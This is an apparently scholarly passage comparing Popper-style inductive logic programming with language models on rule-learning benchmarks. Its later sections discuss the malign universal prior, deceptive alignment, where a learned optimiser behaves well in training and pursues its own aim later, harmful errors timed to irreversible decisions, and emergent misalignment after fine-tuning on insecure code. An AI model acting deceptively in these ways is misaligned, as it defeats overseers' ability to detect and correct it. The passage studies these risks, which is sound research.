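Horn clauses with lists can express any program, so ILP's language is as broad as Solomonoff's, but the hypothesis space of a particular run is much narrower. The ILP system Popper, with fixed limits, is a finite instance of the method Putnam preferred, which is universal only as an architecture. Cropper and Dumančić note that without background knowledge or other restrictions, program learners of this kind become equivalent to universal induction and equally impractical.

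ILP passes the simplicity test most clearly. Popper minimises the number of literals, and the theorem ensures that the search finds the minimum. That number depends on the background knowledge, though. If a user supplies a relation that already means "grandparent", the correct rule needs two literals instead of three. A user can therefore make a rule simpler by choosing the background knowledge, just as one can make any string simple by choosing the universal machine.

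ILP does less well on updating. When an example contradicts a rule that makes definite claims, ILP discards the rule, as Bayes' rule requires. But Popper then keeps one surviving program and ignores the others. After 0101, the Bayesian mixture of two programs gave 0 a probability of 128/129. An ILP system would predict 0 without indicating that another program fits the sequence equally well.

That habit also affects the number of mistakes. Suppose a system searches again after every wrong answer and always uses the first program on its list that fits all the data so far. Each mistake rules out at least one program, so if the correct program is number N on the list, the system makes at most N − 1 mistakes. A system that kept every surviving program and predicted by majority vote would rule out at least half of them with each mistake. With 2.4 million programs, it would make at most 21 mistakes,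 whereas the first system could in principle make more than two million. Popper's ordering by size keeps N low when the correct program is short.

Both limits hold only if the correct program is in the space and the data contain no errors. If no program in the space fits, the original Popper reports failure after searching the whole space, so the user knows that the labels, the background knowledge or the language bias must change. The network trained on two kinds of biased coin gives no such signal when it receives tosses of a fair coin.

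## How do transformers and inductive logic programming compare on the same tasks?

Given the three parent facts and the labelled pairs from the family example, a language model and Popper can both return a rule. For a fair comparison, an experimenter has to give them the same examples and the same background knowledge. This is hard because Popper treats the word "grandparent" only as a label, whereas a language model could write the correct rule from that word alone. Meaningless names such as p1 and p2 remove most of this advantage. The tasks should also be new, because a public benchmark and its solutions may have been in the model's training data. The experimenter should report each system's computing budget, since a model that reasons in writing for half an hour has far more computing time than a solver with a ten-second limit.

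A comparison should also score prediction separately from the ability to state a rule. A learner may predict new cases well but be unable to state the rule behind them, and a stated rule may fit every example it came from but fail on the next one. Existing studies each meet some of these conditions.

### Popper against earlier language models

Gandarela de Souza and colleagues generated 105 small data sets with meaningless names. Depending on the type of rule, the sets averaged 54 to 68 background facts, 17 to 34 positive examples and 3 to 9 negative ones.

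The group classified the hidden rules by how they depend on each other. In a chain, each rule's conclusions feed into one other rule. In a rooted graph, they may feed into several. A disjunctive graph also allows alternative rules for the same concept, just as a parent can be a mother or a father. Each of these types has a recursive version, and a seventh category mixes them all. The group also corrupted the data at levels of 10%, 20% and 30% by adding irrelevant facts, removing relevant ones and withholding some conclusions.

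Each language model had up to four attempts, and after each one a Prolog interpreter reported the rule's scores and the examples the rule misclassified. The final score was F1 on separate test examples. F1 combines precision (the share of accepted examples that are positive) and recall (the share of positive examples that the rule accepts) into a number between 0 and 1.

The two strongest models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, came within about 0.25 of Popper's F1 on average, and the language models were most competitive with Popper when the data were noisy. Noise still lowered their scores on rooted graphs, where GPT-4o fell from 0.75 at the lowest noise level to 0.22 at the highest, and GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 0.56 to 0. Popper was most reliable on chains, where no language model beat it at all three noise levels. Gandarela de Souza and colleagues conclude that long chains of relations are a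 bigger obstacle for language models than complicated dependencies between rules.

Smaller models often failed to write valid Prolog. None of Gemma 7B's answers were valid, and 46% of Llama 3 8B's errors were syntax errors. GPT-4o made only logical errors. Some of the models' rules were valid Prolog but used relations that didn't exist in the data.

F1 is a generous measure here because positive examples greatly outnumber negative ones. If the test examples for rooted graphs had the same ratio of positives to negatives as the data sets overall, a rule that accepted every pair would score about 0.90, well above GPT-4o's best result. The group also deleted recursive rules from the models' answers before scoring, so the recursive categories can't show whether the models could learn recursion. The language models finished about 1,000 times faster than Popper, but the hardware differed so much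 that the group warns against treating this as a measure of efficiency.

### Frontier models on Popper's benchmarks

Later models have closed the gap, at least on easy data. In *ALBI*, Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026) tested language models and Popper on 30 noise-free tasks from Popper's public test suite, including list programs, games and robot strategies. In each attempt, a language model proposed three programs, and Prolog checked them and reported any failures. The group ran the language models on every task twice, once with the original names and once with meaningless ones. Popper ignores names, so it needed only one run.

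| System | Tasks solved | Attempts, original names | Attempts, meaningless names | Average time, original names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 30 of 30 | 6.8 | same | 82 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 of 30 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 334 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 of 30 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 398 seconds |
| GPT 5.4 Pro | 30 of 30 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1,632 seconds |

The models also solved all 30 tasks when the names were replaced with meaningless ones, so they weren't relying on vocabulary alone. But renaming doesn't change a task's structure, so a model that had seen these public tasks in training might still recognise them. The perfect scores also make it impossible to rank the systems by ability.

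Popper's average time depends heavily on one task, which took 1,186 seconds of a permitted 1,200. The other 29 averaged about 44 seconds. The language models solved the slow task in one or two attempts, which suggests that their training helped them choose which programs to try. They also had less guidance than Popper, which received limits on the number of rules, conditions and variables. The models received only the permitted relations and the direction of their arguments. GPT 5.4 Pro also used Prolog's built-in list notation, which was not in the task descriptions and which Popper could not generate.

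Success in this study meant fitting the supplied examples, which does not guarantee a correct program, as one task shows. The task was to learn, from positive examples only, a standard method for working out which variables in a computer program may point to which others. Gemini immediately wrote the four textbook rules. Popper found a program that fitted the examples through coincidences in the data and would fail on larger programs. GPT 5.4 Pro first wrote a correct rule, then damaged it when asked to simplify its answer. With no negative examples to rule out overgeneral programs, a preference for short programs did harm, and Gemini's prior knowledge of the method helped more than the data did.

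Smaller language models may still be behind inductive logic programming. *CRAFT* (2026), which describes a system for adapting robots to new settings, compares each approach with a third learner. In unfamiliar contexts, that learner outscored Popper by 0.075 and a language model with 8 billion parameters by 0.235. The figures come from different test sites, so they only suggest that Popper did better than the language model. The language model's rules were mostly too narrow. Popper needed about one second per learning call. It guarantees a smallest program, but when several programs were equally good, its choice depended on a random seed.

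### New tasks about trains

To rule out memorised answers, Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *SLR*, built a generator that can produce new ILP tasks indefinitely. It picks a hidden rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a long car", then creates random trains and uses the rule to label them. Their benchmark, SLR-Bench, has 20 levels. Tasks at the first level have two trains and a rule with one condition. Tasks at the last have 32 trains and a rule with five conditions, not counting those that only link a train to its cars. From level 6 on, a language model writes 30% of the hidden rules, some of which involve counting or recursion.

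Each model had one attempt at each of 1,000 test tasks. The table shows the share of tasks solved in each group of five levels. GPT-5 and o3, both from OpenAI, reason at length before they answer, so their scores reflect thousands of passes through a network. GPT-4o and Llama answer more directly.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 90% | 72% | 46% |
| o3 | 99% | 93% | 74% | 45% |
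| GPT-4o | 93% | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training on similar tasks | 96% | 54% | 18% | 5% |

The last row shows how training-time induction can improve in-context induction. The group trained Llama on basic, easy and medium tasks whose rules did not appear in the test. Llama then solved a few of the hard tasks, and its score on tasks about houses, which used a different vocabulary, rose from 10.3% to 42.3%. The model had therefore learned something about finding rules in general as well as about trains.

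When models failed, their rules were usually valid Prolog but wrong. About 20% of all answers had eight or more conditions, and only 14% of these were correct. The smallest models often wrote the name of a particular car where the rule needed a variable, which is close to listing the positive examples as facts.

An answer counts as correct if it separates the trains in the prompt, even if it would fail on new ones. The basic levels have few trains to separate, so high scores there mean little. The tasks are written as logical facts, so ILP systems could attempt them, but the leaderboard includes only language models. Its newest entry is GPT-5, so the 46% is probably too low for the later models that Benterki and colleagues tested.

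### Whether longer reasoning helps

SLR-Bench provides two kinds of evidence about longer reasoning that seem to conflict. One comes from varying how much a model reasons on the same tasks.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Medium | Hard | Cost of 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Low | 20% | 7% | $4 |
| GPT-5 mini | Default | 41% | 20% | $12 |
| GPT-5 mini | High | 63% | 38% | $28 |
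| o4-mini | Low | 25% | 9% | $7 |
| o4-mini | Default | 52% | 13% | $21 |
| o4-mini | High | 40% | 21% | $24 |

More reasoning helped in every comparison except one, where o4-mini did worse on the medium tasks at its highest setting. GPT-5 mini solved about five times as many hard tasks at high effort as at low effort, for about seven times the cost.

The other evidence is how accuracy varied with answer length in a version of Llama 70B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Among the shortest 10% of its answers, 96% were correct, while the longest 30% were all wrong. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign that long reasoning tends to go wrong.

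Task difficulty could produce the same pattern. This model solved 98% of the basic tasks, 67% of the easy ones, 8% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. If it wrote more on harder tasks, its shortest quarter of answers would be about 98% correct and its longest half about 6% correct, which is close to what the group observed. Some long answers did degenerate into repetition, but longer reasoning mostly did better in the comparison on identical tasks, which is better evidence.

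### Formulas for small invented worlds

A solver and a language model may also succeed on different problems. *Hypothesis Frontier* (Batzoglou, 2026) uses problems that each describe several small worlds of objects with two properties, P and Q, and two relations, R and S. The learner must find one logical formula that picks out the right objects in every world. The language models had up to six rounds, with software that checked, repaired and simplified their formulas. The two competing systems used no language model and were built on the general-purpose solver Z3, which had 30 minutes per problem.

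Over the rounds, the language models went from solving 4.7% of a set of 300 problems to solving 29.0%. Batzoglou gave 64 especially difficult problems to a different group of models, which included newer ones, and their success rate rose from 29.9% to 59.4%. The language-model approach succeeded in more cases where a Z3 system failed than vice versa. However, the better Z3 system solved some problems that the language models missed, and trying Z3 first raised the overall success rate by 2.2 to 11.5 percentage points.

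Batzoglou treats the Z3 systems as reference points because they search different spaces with different amounts of computing. The Z3 systems also aren't ILP systems in the usual sense, though they search a fixed logical language as ILP does. The results therefore don't show which approach is better, only that each solves some tasks the other doesn't.

Batzoglou also tested the formulas on new worlds. Finding compact formulas that worked there was harder than fitting the training worlds. Language models often wrote long formulas that treated each training world as a special case. Simplifying these formulas without changing their predictions on the training worlds only modestly improved results on new worlds.

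### Rules that an efficient algorithm can learn

A low score is hard to interpret if the examples may not contain enough information to find the rule. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using string-rewriting rules that a known algorithm can recover in a reasonable time from a suitable set of examples. One rule might change every "a" that follows a "b" into "b". Each change depends on a short window of characters, and the researchers told the models the window's size, the alphabet and the general type of rule.

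In one demanding setting, each function used three rules, with an alphabet of four letters and a window of four characters. The group's formula gives about 2.8 million possible sets of rules for this setting. The known algorithm needs the outputs for all 340 strings of up to four letters, and the models received twice as many examples. Five of the six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, never produced a set of rules that reproduced all the examples. The sixth, OpenAI's o3-mini, did so for one to three of the ten functions for each type of rule.

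On partial scores, o3-mini recovered between 63% and 73% of the individual rules, but one missing or incorrect rule made the whole set count as wrong. The models' most common error was missing a rule completely, followed by writing a rule that was too general.

Hua and colleagues also found that models reproduced the examples less often when they received more of them, and they conclude that extra data confuses language models. Part of this effect may come from the score, which counts a success only if the rules fit every example. If a model always wrote rules that were right for 99.9% of strings, its rules would have about a 71% chance of fitting 340 examples but only a 26% chance of fitting 1,360. This would also help to explain why repeating the same examples did less harm than adding new ones, since repeats can't expose new errors. Testing the rules on a fixed set of new strings would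 give a clearer answer.

On some simple rules in the benchmark, language models from early 2025 did far worse than a specialised algorithm. That algorithm works only for rules of this type, so using it is comparable to giving an ILP system exactly the right language bias. Hua and colleagues tested neither an ILP system nor any model newer than o3-mini.

### Predicting cases and stating the rule

In a 2016 psychology experiment by Piantadosi and colleagues, volunteers saw sets of coloured shapes in different sizes and had to work out which ones were "wudsy". The hidden rule might be "blue or small", or it might depend on the rest of the set, as in "the same colour as another object". In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave language models written versions of the same 112 problems. The models labelled about 75 objects for each rule and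 saw the correct labels after every set.

They compared the models with people and with a Bayesian program that searches over explicit rules. That program resembles an ILP system, though it isn't one, because its designers supplied its logical vocabulary. In a further test, they asked GPT-4 to state its current rule each time it labelled a set. The table gives accuracy on the last quarter of the objects and the share of final rules that matched the true one. Simple rules use only "and", "or" and "not", while relational rules compare an object with others in its set.

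| Learner | Accuracy, simple rules | Accuracy, relational rules | Rule found, simple | Rule found, relational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 79% | not measured | not measured |
| GPT-4, labels only | 99% | 74% | not measured | not measured |
| GPT-4, stating its rule | 93% | 69% | 44% | 0% |
| Bayesian program | 99% | 88% | 82% | 23% |

On the simple rules, GPT-4 labelled objects as accurately as people did, but more than half of the rules it stated were wrong. It tended to write long lists of special cases. When the true rule was "blue or green", for instance, GPT-4's final rule accepted green objects along with blue triangles and rectangles, which fitted 95% of the labels. The Bayesian program found the shorter rule "not yellow", which fitted all of them. On the relational rules, where ILP's variables are most useful, none of GPT-4's final answers compared one object with another.

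Loo and colleagues also tested how well the learners matched people's answers, including their mistakes. They fine-tuned Gemma 7B on human responses, as earlier researchers had fitted the Bayesian program to human data. On new lists of objects, the fine-tuned model explained 84.8% of the variation in people's answers and fitted them better than the Bayesian program did. Leaving 20 of the rules out of the fine-tuning made no significant difference to the model's fit on those rules. But fine-tuning hardly improved the fit on rules about majority and minority colours, which use concepts missing from the fine-tuning data.

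Matching people's answers closely is different from being good at induction. Another version of Gemma, trained on the correct labels, was more accurate but explained only 57.6% of the variation in human answers. Loo and colleagues suggest that people may themselves add special cases as they go instead of looking for the shortest rule.

### Comparison by criterion

The evidence differs greatly from one criterion to another. The last column covers only studies that tested both approaches on the same tasks.

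| Criterion | ILP | Language models | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Sometimes a handful of examples, given a suitable language bias | Often a few dozen examples in the prompt, after training on vast amounts of text | No comparable evidence on how performance changes with the number of examples |
| Prior knowledge supplied | Relations, types and limits on the rules, chosen by the user | Mostly learned in training | In Benterki and colleagues' tests, models solved the same 30 tasks as Popper with fewer restrictions |
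| Noise | Some systems weigh errors against program size | GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.22 on rooted graphs | Models competed best with Popper on noisy data, according to Gandarela de Souza and colleagues |
| Scale | Search grows rapidly with more relations and longer rules | Accuracy falls with longer rules and more examples on SLR-Bench | No comparable evidence on large tasks |
| Raw input | Most systems need logical facts | Can read ordinary text | No comparable evidence, because the shared tasks supply logical facts |
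| Guarantees | Popper finds a smallest fitting program if its space contains one | None, though a separate checker can confirm that a rule fits the examples | No experiment needed, because the difference follows from the methods |
| Readable output | The stated rule produces the predictions | GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule 96% of the time on simple rules | Popper and frontier models wrote programs of similar length, averaging 2.7 to 2.9 rules |

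## Could a very general inducer adopt hypotheses that work against its users?

Breadth, the first of the four tests, may have a drawback. Solomonoff's mixture contains every program, including programs that compute whole worlds with intelligent inhabitants. If those inhabitants guessed that someone was using their world's output as a prediction, they might try to influence that prediction. According to the malign prior argument, a universal prior gives weight to such hypotheses, perhaps a great deal. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the argument in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, and Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) develops it at length. Nobody has proved the conclusion, and no experiment can test it directly because nobody can compute the universal prior.

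Suppose a laboratory feeds a camera's output to a Solomonoff inductor and bases its decisions on the predictions. The correct hypothesis is a program that computes our universe and outputs what the camera records. A rival program computes a different, simpler universe and takes its output from a particular location there. A civilisation in that universe simulates ours, works out what the camera will record, and writes the result at that location. The rival program predicts perfectly for as long as the civilisation chooses to write the correct result.

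### Agents inside short programs

The argument depends on short programs that describe worlds with agents in them. Xu estimates the length of one using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. The rule takes between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for an instruction that reads one cell at regular intervals. With the 6-byte version of the rule, the total is about 16 bytes, and he considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range.

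The size of the starting pattern is a guess. Xu's evidence is that a pattern of 10 cells can grow forever and that one of 12 cells can copy itself in a related game, but neither is close to intelligent life. He compares the total with the data a predictor would have seen before any important decision, which he puts at a million bytes or more. This suggests that the agents' world would take up little of the program, but it doesn't show that the program is shorter than the true account, since both have to reproduce the same million bytes.

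Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then turn harmful without the added length of an instruction to do so. The program computes a world whose inhabitants decide for themselves to predict well until an important moment arrives. Their plan follows from the laws of their world, so it adds nothing to the program's length.

### Guessing which predictions matter

The agents also need a target. In Christiano's scenario, they discover that their physics is simple, infer that their behaviour contributes to the universal prior, and search other worlds for people who use the prior to make important decisions. One tempting target would be a decision about which computer program to write and run next.

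The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) objects in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* that the agents live in a computable world, so they can't simulate anyone who uses the universal prior, which is uncomputable. They can only study people who use a computable substitute. Anyone designing a practical substitute would favour programs that give answers quickly, and the agents' program is extremely slow because it has to compute a universe until life evolves in it. The agents can therefore have much influence only over the universal prior, whose users they can't simulate.

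A commenter replied that the agents could reason about the prior's users without simulating them exactly, just as a chess program can play well even if it treats its opponent's distant moves as random. But nostalgebraist doubts that the errors from such approximations would stay harmless. The agents would be modelling people whose predictor contains a rough model of the agents, which contains a rougher model of the people, and so on. In some physical systems, a small part can change the overall behaviour, as the thin layer of air next to a wing does. Neither side has a mathematical model of the situation, so the reply shows at most that the scenario is possible.

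Civilisations with opposite aims might also cancel each other out. Xu answers that a hypothesis's weight falls exponentially with its length, so the simplest civilisation might dominate any particular decision. Alternatively, 100 equally simple civilisations could each act with a probability of 1%. Choosing to act with that probability adds only about 7 bits to a hypothesis's length.

### Controlling the output

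Even if the agents know what they want to say, they still need to know which part of their world the program reads. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* argues that they can't find out, because nothing in their world depends on what the program writes to its output tape. In the critic's example, a machine has 80 instructions for the output tape, each of which could write 0, write 1 or do nothing. The agents might know everything else about the machine and still face 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which intelligence can't reduce without evidence.

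Christiano replies that the true account has the same problem. None of those simple output rules would print the data from a particular camera on Earth, so the true program needs a long extra procedure to find and read the camera. He thinks far more procedures of that length would read something that a determined civilisation could control, such as the highest-energy events in its universe or a pattern of star-sized clumps of matter. The civilisation could use many of these channels at once.

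He concedes that the camera has the advantages of existing earlier in history and in a world with fewer interesting structures to confuse a search. The reply is a good answer to the claim that control is impossible, since the agents only have to do better than an ordinary camera. But it relies on intuition to compare the numbers of suitable procedures, which nobody has counted.

### Why the agents' program might be shorter

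The true account has to pick out the camera from every place in the universe that could supply data, including the insides of stars. The agents would ignore nearly all of those places because nobody makes decisions there. This narrower choice takes fewer bits, and the saving might pay for the description of the agents' world. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| What the program must specify | True account | Account with agents |
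|---|---|---|
| The agents' world and its output channel | 0 bits | 150 bits |
| The laws and starting conditions of our universe | 500 bits | 500 bits |
| Which stream of data to predict | 300 bits | 140 bits |
| Total | 800 bits | 790 bits |

The agents' program is 10 bits shorter than the true hypothesis, so it starts with 1,024 times the weight. If the agents' world took 170 bits to describe, the true hypothesis would instead be 10 bits shorter.

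Xu estimates two parts of the saving. Agents would concentrate on users whose version of the prior makes the agents' own world simple, and he guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion has such users. He also guesses that one decision in 1,000 is important enough to target. Together these would save 30 to 40 bits, less than the 80 bits in the shortest world he considers. Most of the saving would therefore have to come from ignoring places with no decision-makers, and Xu gives no figure for that.

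This step changed Cole Wyeth's mind, as he explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He had assumed that Solomonoff induction is the correct way to reason, so if it gives significant weight to hypotheses involving simulators, we should too. He had also thought that the agents would need as many bits as anyone else to specify our planet. He now accepts that they might need far fewer, because looking only for decision-makers could supply most of that information.

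Wyeth also sees a real mistake in the prior. People know that any predictor is part of the world it predicts, but Solomonoff's prior gives no preference to data that reach a computer inside that world. Under this prior, it is therefore an unlikely coincidence that the data come from a robot's camera, and a hypothesis about interested simulators explains the coincidence. He compares this with the argument that a conscious being, surprised not to be a rock, should conclude that a conscious creator made it.

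Wyeth still has many reservations about the argument. It requires the agents' world to be simple but also to produce intelligent life fairly early, because pointing to a very late time could take many bits. The inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes, have enormous computing power, and perhaps coordinate with civilisations they can't simulate. Our own universe must also be computable. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but he guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice.

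### What the error bounds guarantee

Solomonoff's error bounds seem to offer protection, because a hypothesis loses weight whenever it predicts badly. Suppose only the true hypothesis and a set of harmful ones remain, and the harmful ones together have 1,024 times the weight of the true one. From then on, the inducer's total regret relative to the true hypothesis is at most log2(1,025), or about 10 bits.

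If all the programs make definite predictions, this allows at most ten wrong guesses, because each wrong guess removes at least half of the remaining weight.

Few users would mind ten errors in a million predictions if they fell at random, but harmful programs could make them on the most important decisions. If all the harmful programs gave the same false answer, the predictor would give it a probability of 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%. The error would eliminate them all, but too late if the decision was irreversible. Training on more data beforehand doesn't help, because these programs predict that data correctly.

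Commenters on Wyeth's post disagreed about this. One pointed out that similar bounds hold for a predictor limited to programs of a fixed length and running time. Another replied that harmful programs can stay well within such a bound by timing their errors, or by giving false answers about actions that nobody is likely to take. The second tactic may never be penalized, because a user who asks for forecasts of two plans and follows the one with the better forecast will never get data about the other.

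As a partial defence, Wyeth argues that the obvious moments for an attack are those with short descriptions, which become rarer over time because there are only so many short descriptions. A predictor that survives them all should learn that no one is going to interfere. But the complexity of successive moments grows very slowly, and he accepts that the possibility of interference could influence predictions for many years.

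Jessica Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers an inductor that predicts what a person will conclude after thinking about a problem for a year in a sealed room. Others can act on the prediction immediately, and the inductor receives the real answer only after the year ends. The bound still limits the inductor's total error, but people could spend the year making decisions based on one false prediction. A low average error is therefore not enough to make induction benign in Taylor's sense.

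The bounds are also weaker for systems that act. AIXI is an idealised agent that uses Solomonoff's mixture to choose its actions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that some universal priors make it misbehave permanently. For any computable policy, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI stick to that policy as long as the rewards it expects do not fall too low. The prior gives great weight to worlds where departing from the policy is disastrous, so AIXI never departs from it and never finds out that the disaster isn't real. Deliberate exploration can reduce the problem. These theorems are about agents with badly chosen priors, and they don't show that a pure predictor with an ordinary prior contains scheming civilisations.

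### A version without Solomonoff induction

Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the argument doesn't depend on the universal prior. He imagines a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts the results of decisions. Humanity is in dispute with an alien civilisation and asks the oracle whether humanity's president will be happier in ten years after going to war or after giving in. Ordinary reasoning favours war, but the oracle also considers that it might be inside a simulation. If it thought this likely, its honest forecast would depend on what the simulators planned to show it, and they could choose whatever outcome would produce the advice they wanted.

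A reviewer of Xu's post reaches a similar conclusion. In the reviewer's view, the danger arises only if the learner prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and is intelligent enough to reason about which civilisations would run simulations. The learner does not have to run those simulations itself, so limiting its computing time might not be enough. Another commenter replied that people rarely trust such abstract arguments enough to act against what is in front of them, and that designers might build a similar caution into an AI system.

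The general version avoids nostalgebraist's objection about uncomputable priors, but it works only if a predictor gives speculation about simulators more weight than ordinary evidence. Nobody has shown that a capable predictor would do so.

### From universal priors to trained networks

A transformer can't run the original scenario, because it runs a fixed number of layers per token, whereas the agents' program has to compute the history of a universe. Even with a long chain of thought, a network could at most reason about such a civilisation. Xu notes that a "speed prior", which penalises running time as well as length, might reduce the agents' weight because their program has so much to compute, though a fast program could still contain a slower and less trustworthy search.

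Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) describe a closer concern in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A chess engine does this when it compares moves. Gradient descent is also an optimiser, since it searches for weights with low loss. The network it finds may be just a collection of useful rules of thumb, or it may be a learned optimiser with its own objective.

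Training scores only the network's outputs, so it can't distinguish between objectives that produce the same outputs on the training data. The network might learn a rough substitute that happens to match the intended objective on that data. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a more worrying case called deceptive alignment. In this case, the system has an objective that extends beyond the current training step, understands that training will change it if it performs badly, and expects that threat to end eventually. Such a system would have a reason to perform well in training and pursue its own objective afterwards.

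This resembles the plan of Xu's civilisations, except that the learned optimiser is in the network's own weights rather than in another universe. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post treats the malign prior argument as the same idea applied to Solomonoff induction. They add that a learner that made perfect use of its computing power would not contain a better predictor. Real training methods are less efficient, so they might find one.

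In their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect learned optimisers in some cases, but they don't report a trained example. A short search procedure can replace a long list of responses to different situations, so a bias towards simple functions might favour it. But searching takes computation every time the network runs, and a network with few layers may do better with stored rules. The volume argument doesn't settle whether training would favour learned optimisers, because nobody has measured how much of a large transformer's weight space they occupy. Researchers have since observed models that generalise in ways their developers didn't intend, but that behaviour alone doesn't show that a model searches internally.

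Error bounds, including Bushnaq's bound for learning over weights, give less protection here because they require a learner that keeps updating. A deployed network usually has fixed weights, so a harmful error doesn't change them, and the network can repeat it whenever the same situation arises.

### Asking a person when hypotheses disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes a way to make rare but harmful errors less likely. The system imitates a human demonstrator, using a Bayesian posterior over models of what the person would do. It considers every model whose weight is above a threshold relative to the models ranked higher, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

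Suppose three leading models give the action "approve" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the only alternative is "refuse". The system takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, so it approves with probability 0.1 (from the third model) and refuses with probability 0.1 (from the first). It asks for help with the remaining probability, 0.8. If the person's answers later discredit the third model, the system approves with probability 0.8, refuses with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.1.

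As long as the true model of the person is among the leading ones, the system is never more likely to take an action on its own than the person would be to take it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that an event that would be unlikely with the person in charge therefore stays unlikely with the system in charge, within a stated limit, and that requests for help become rare over time. A harmful model that behaves well until a crucial decision gains little, because it disagrees with the true model at that point, so the system asks the person, whose answer then counts against the harmful model.

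The protection depends on the threshold. If harmful models are 10 bits ahead, the true model has only 1/1,025 of the weight, so the threshold must be below about 0.1%. A lead of 30 bits would require a threshold below one in a billion. A lower threshold admits more models, which disagree more often, so the guaranteed limit on requests rises. The reviewer of Xu's post expects the lead to be so large that no practical threshold would work. This disagreement is about the size of the malign prior effect, not the theorem. The theorem also assumes that the true model is in the system's hypothesis class and that the person can answer before any harm occurs.

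An ILP system with a small hypothesis space could use a similar rule, by listing every program that fits the data and asking the user whenever two disagree. This is harder with a transformer because gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference. It produces one setting of the weights, without alternatives or posterior probabilities. Developers could train several networks and ask for help when their outputs differ, but networks with the same architecture and data may share the same flaw. No theorem ensures that one of them has learned the intended rule, so their agreement wouldn't provide the guarantee that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved.

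## What have trained models inferred that their developers did not intend?

A model may learn a rule that fits its training data but differs from the one its developers intended. Researchers have studied the consequences by fine-tuning language models (training them further on a smaller data set) and then asking them questions that the new data don't cover.

### Facts that no document states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about places identified only by meaningless labels. One statement gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km, which puts the city on a circle around Sydney. A second distance usually leaves two possible points, and a third determines which is correct. The city was Paris, but the training documents never named it, and the known cities they mentioned were all at least 2,000 km away.

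The group used five hidden cities, with 5,045 examples for each. When asked which city a label stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They also gave the correct local food a probability of 57% when the other options came from neighbouring countries. The models answered without examples in the prompt or written reasoning. As a control, the group checked how often the models gave the same answers for other labels, and these scores were consistently lower.

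Other models were trained only on the inputs and outputs of unnamed functions, but could write code for functions such as x + 14 and compute their inverses. In another task, each model was trained on single tosses of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling the two biases apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. For 22 of 24 models, the probability given to each answer showed which coin the model had been trained on. The models did poorly, though better than the baseline, when the data mixed two functions without naming either.

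When GPT-3.5 received up to 200 of the documents in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned, it did worse and essentially failed on three of the five tasks. This suggests that the fine-tuned models made the inference during training rather than when they answered. The comparison doesn't show that induction during training is generally stronger than in-context induction, because fine-tuning used far more examples and the models could not reason in writing about the documents in their prompts.

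GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which both were tested. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a related inference by GPT-4o, a later model. After training on the names and descriptions of invented chatbots, GPT-4o could name at least one of them from examples of its characteristic replies.

These results matter to developers who remove dangerous facts from training data. A filter that checks one document at a time would not remove a list of distances, even if together they identify the city. But the experiments supplied thousands of examples about each hidden fact under a consistent label, whereas in real training data the evidence is scattered among unrelated documents. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. Removing explicit statements therefore probably still helps, but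 developers also need to test whether the trained model can produce the facts they removed.

### A narrow fault that spreads

Models can also infer facts about themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) mentions models that learned to choose risky options and could then report "I am risky". In a similar experiment, models trained on insecure code said that their code was insecure.

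In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws, with no warning to the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This spread of harmful behaviour from a narrow task is called emergent misalignment.

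The original study included two control groups of models, and neither became broadly harmful. One was trained on secure answers to the same requests. The other was trained on the same insecure answers, but the users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect on the standard questions.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original rate was 20% on eight questions selected because they produced interesting behaviour, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences and compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became more harmful. Of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B,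 both very large, did so in both training runs. Three others did so in one run.

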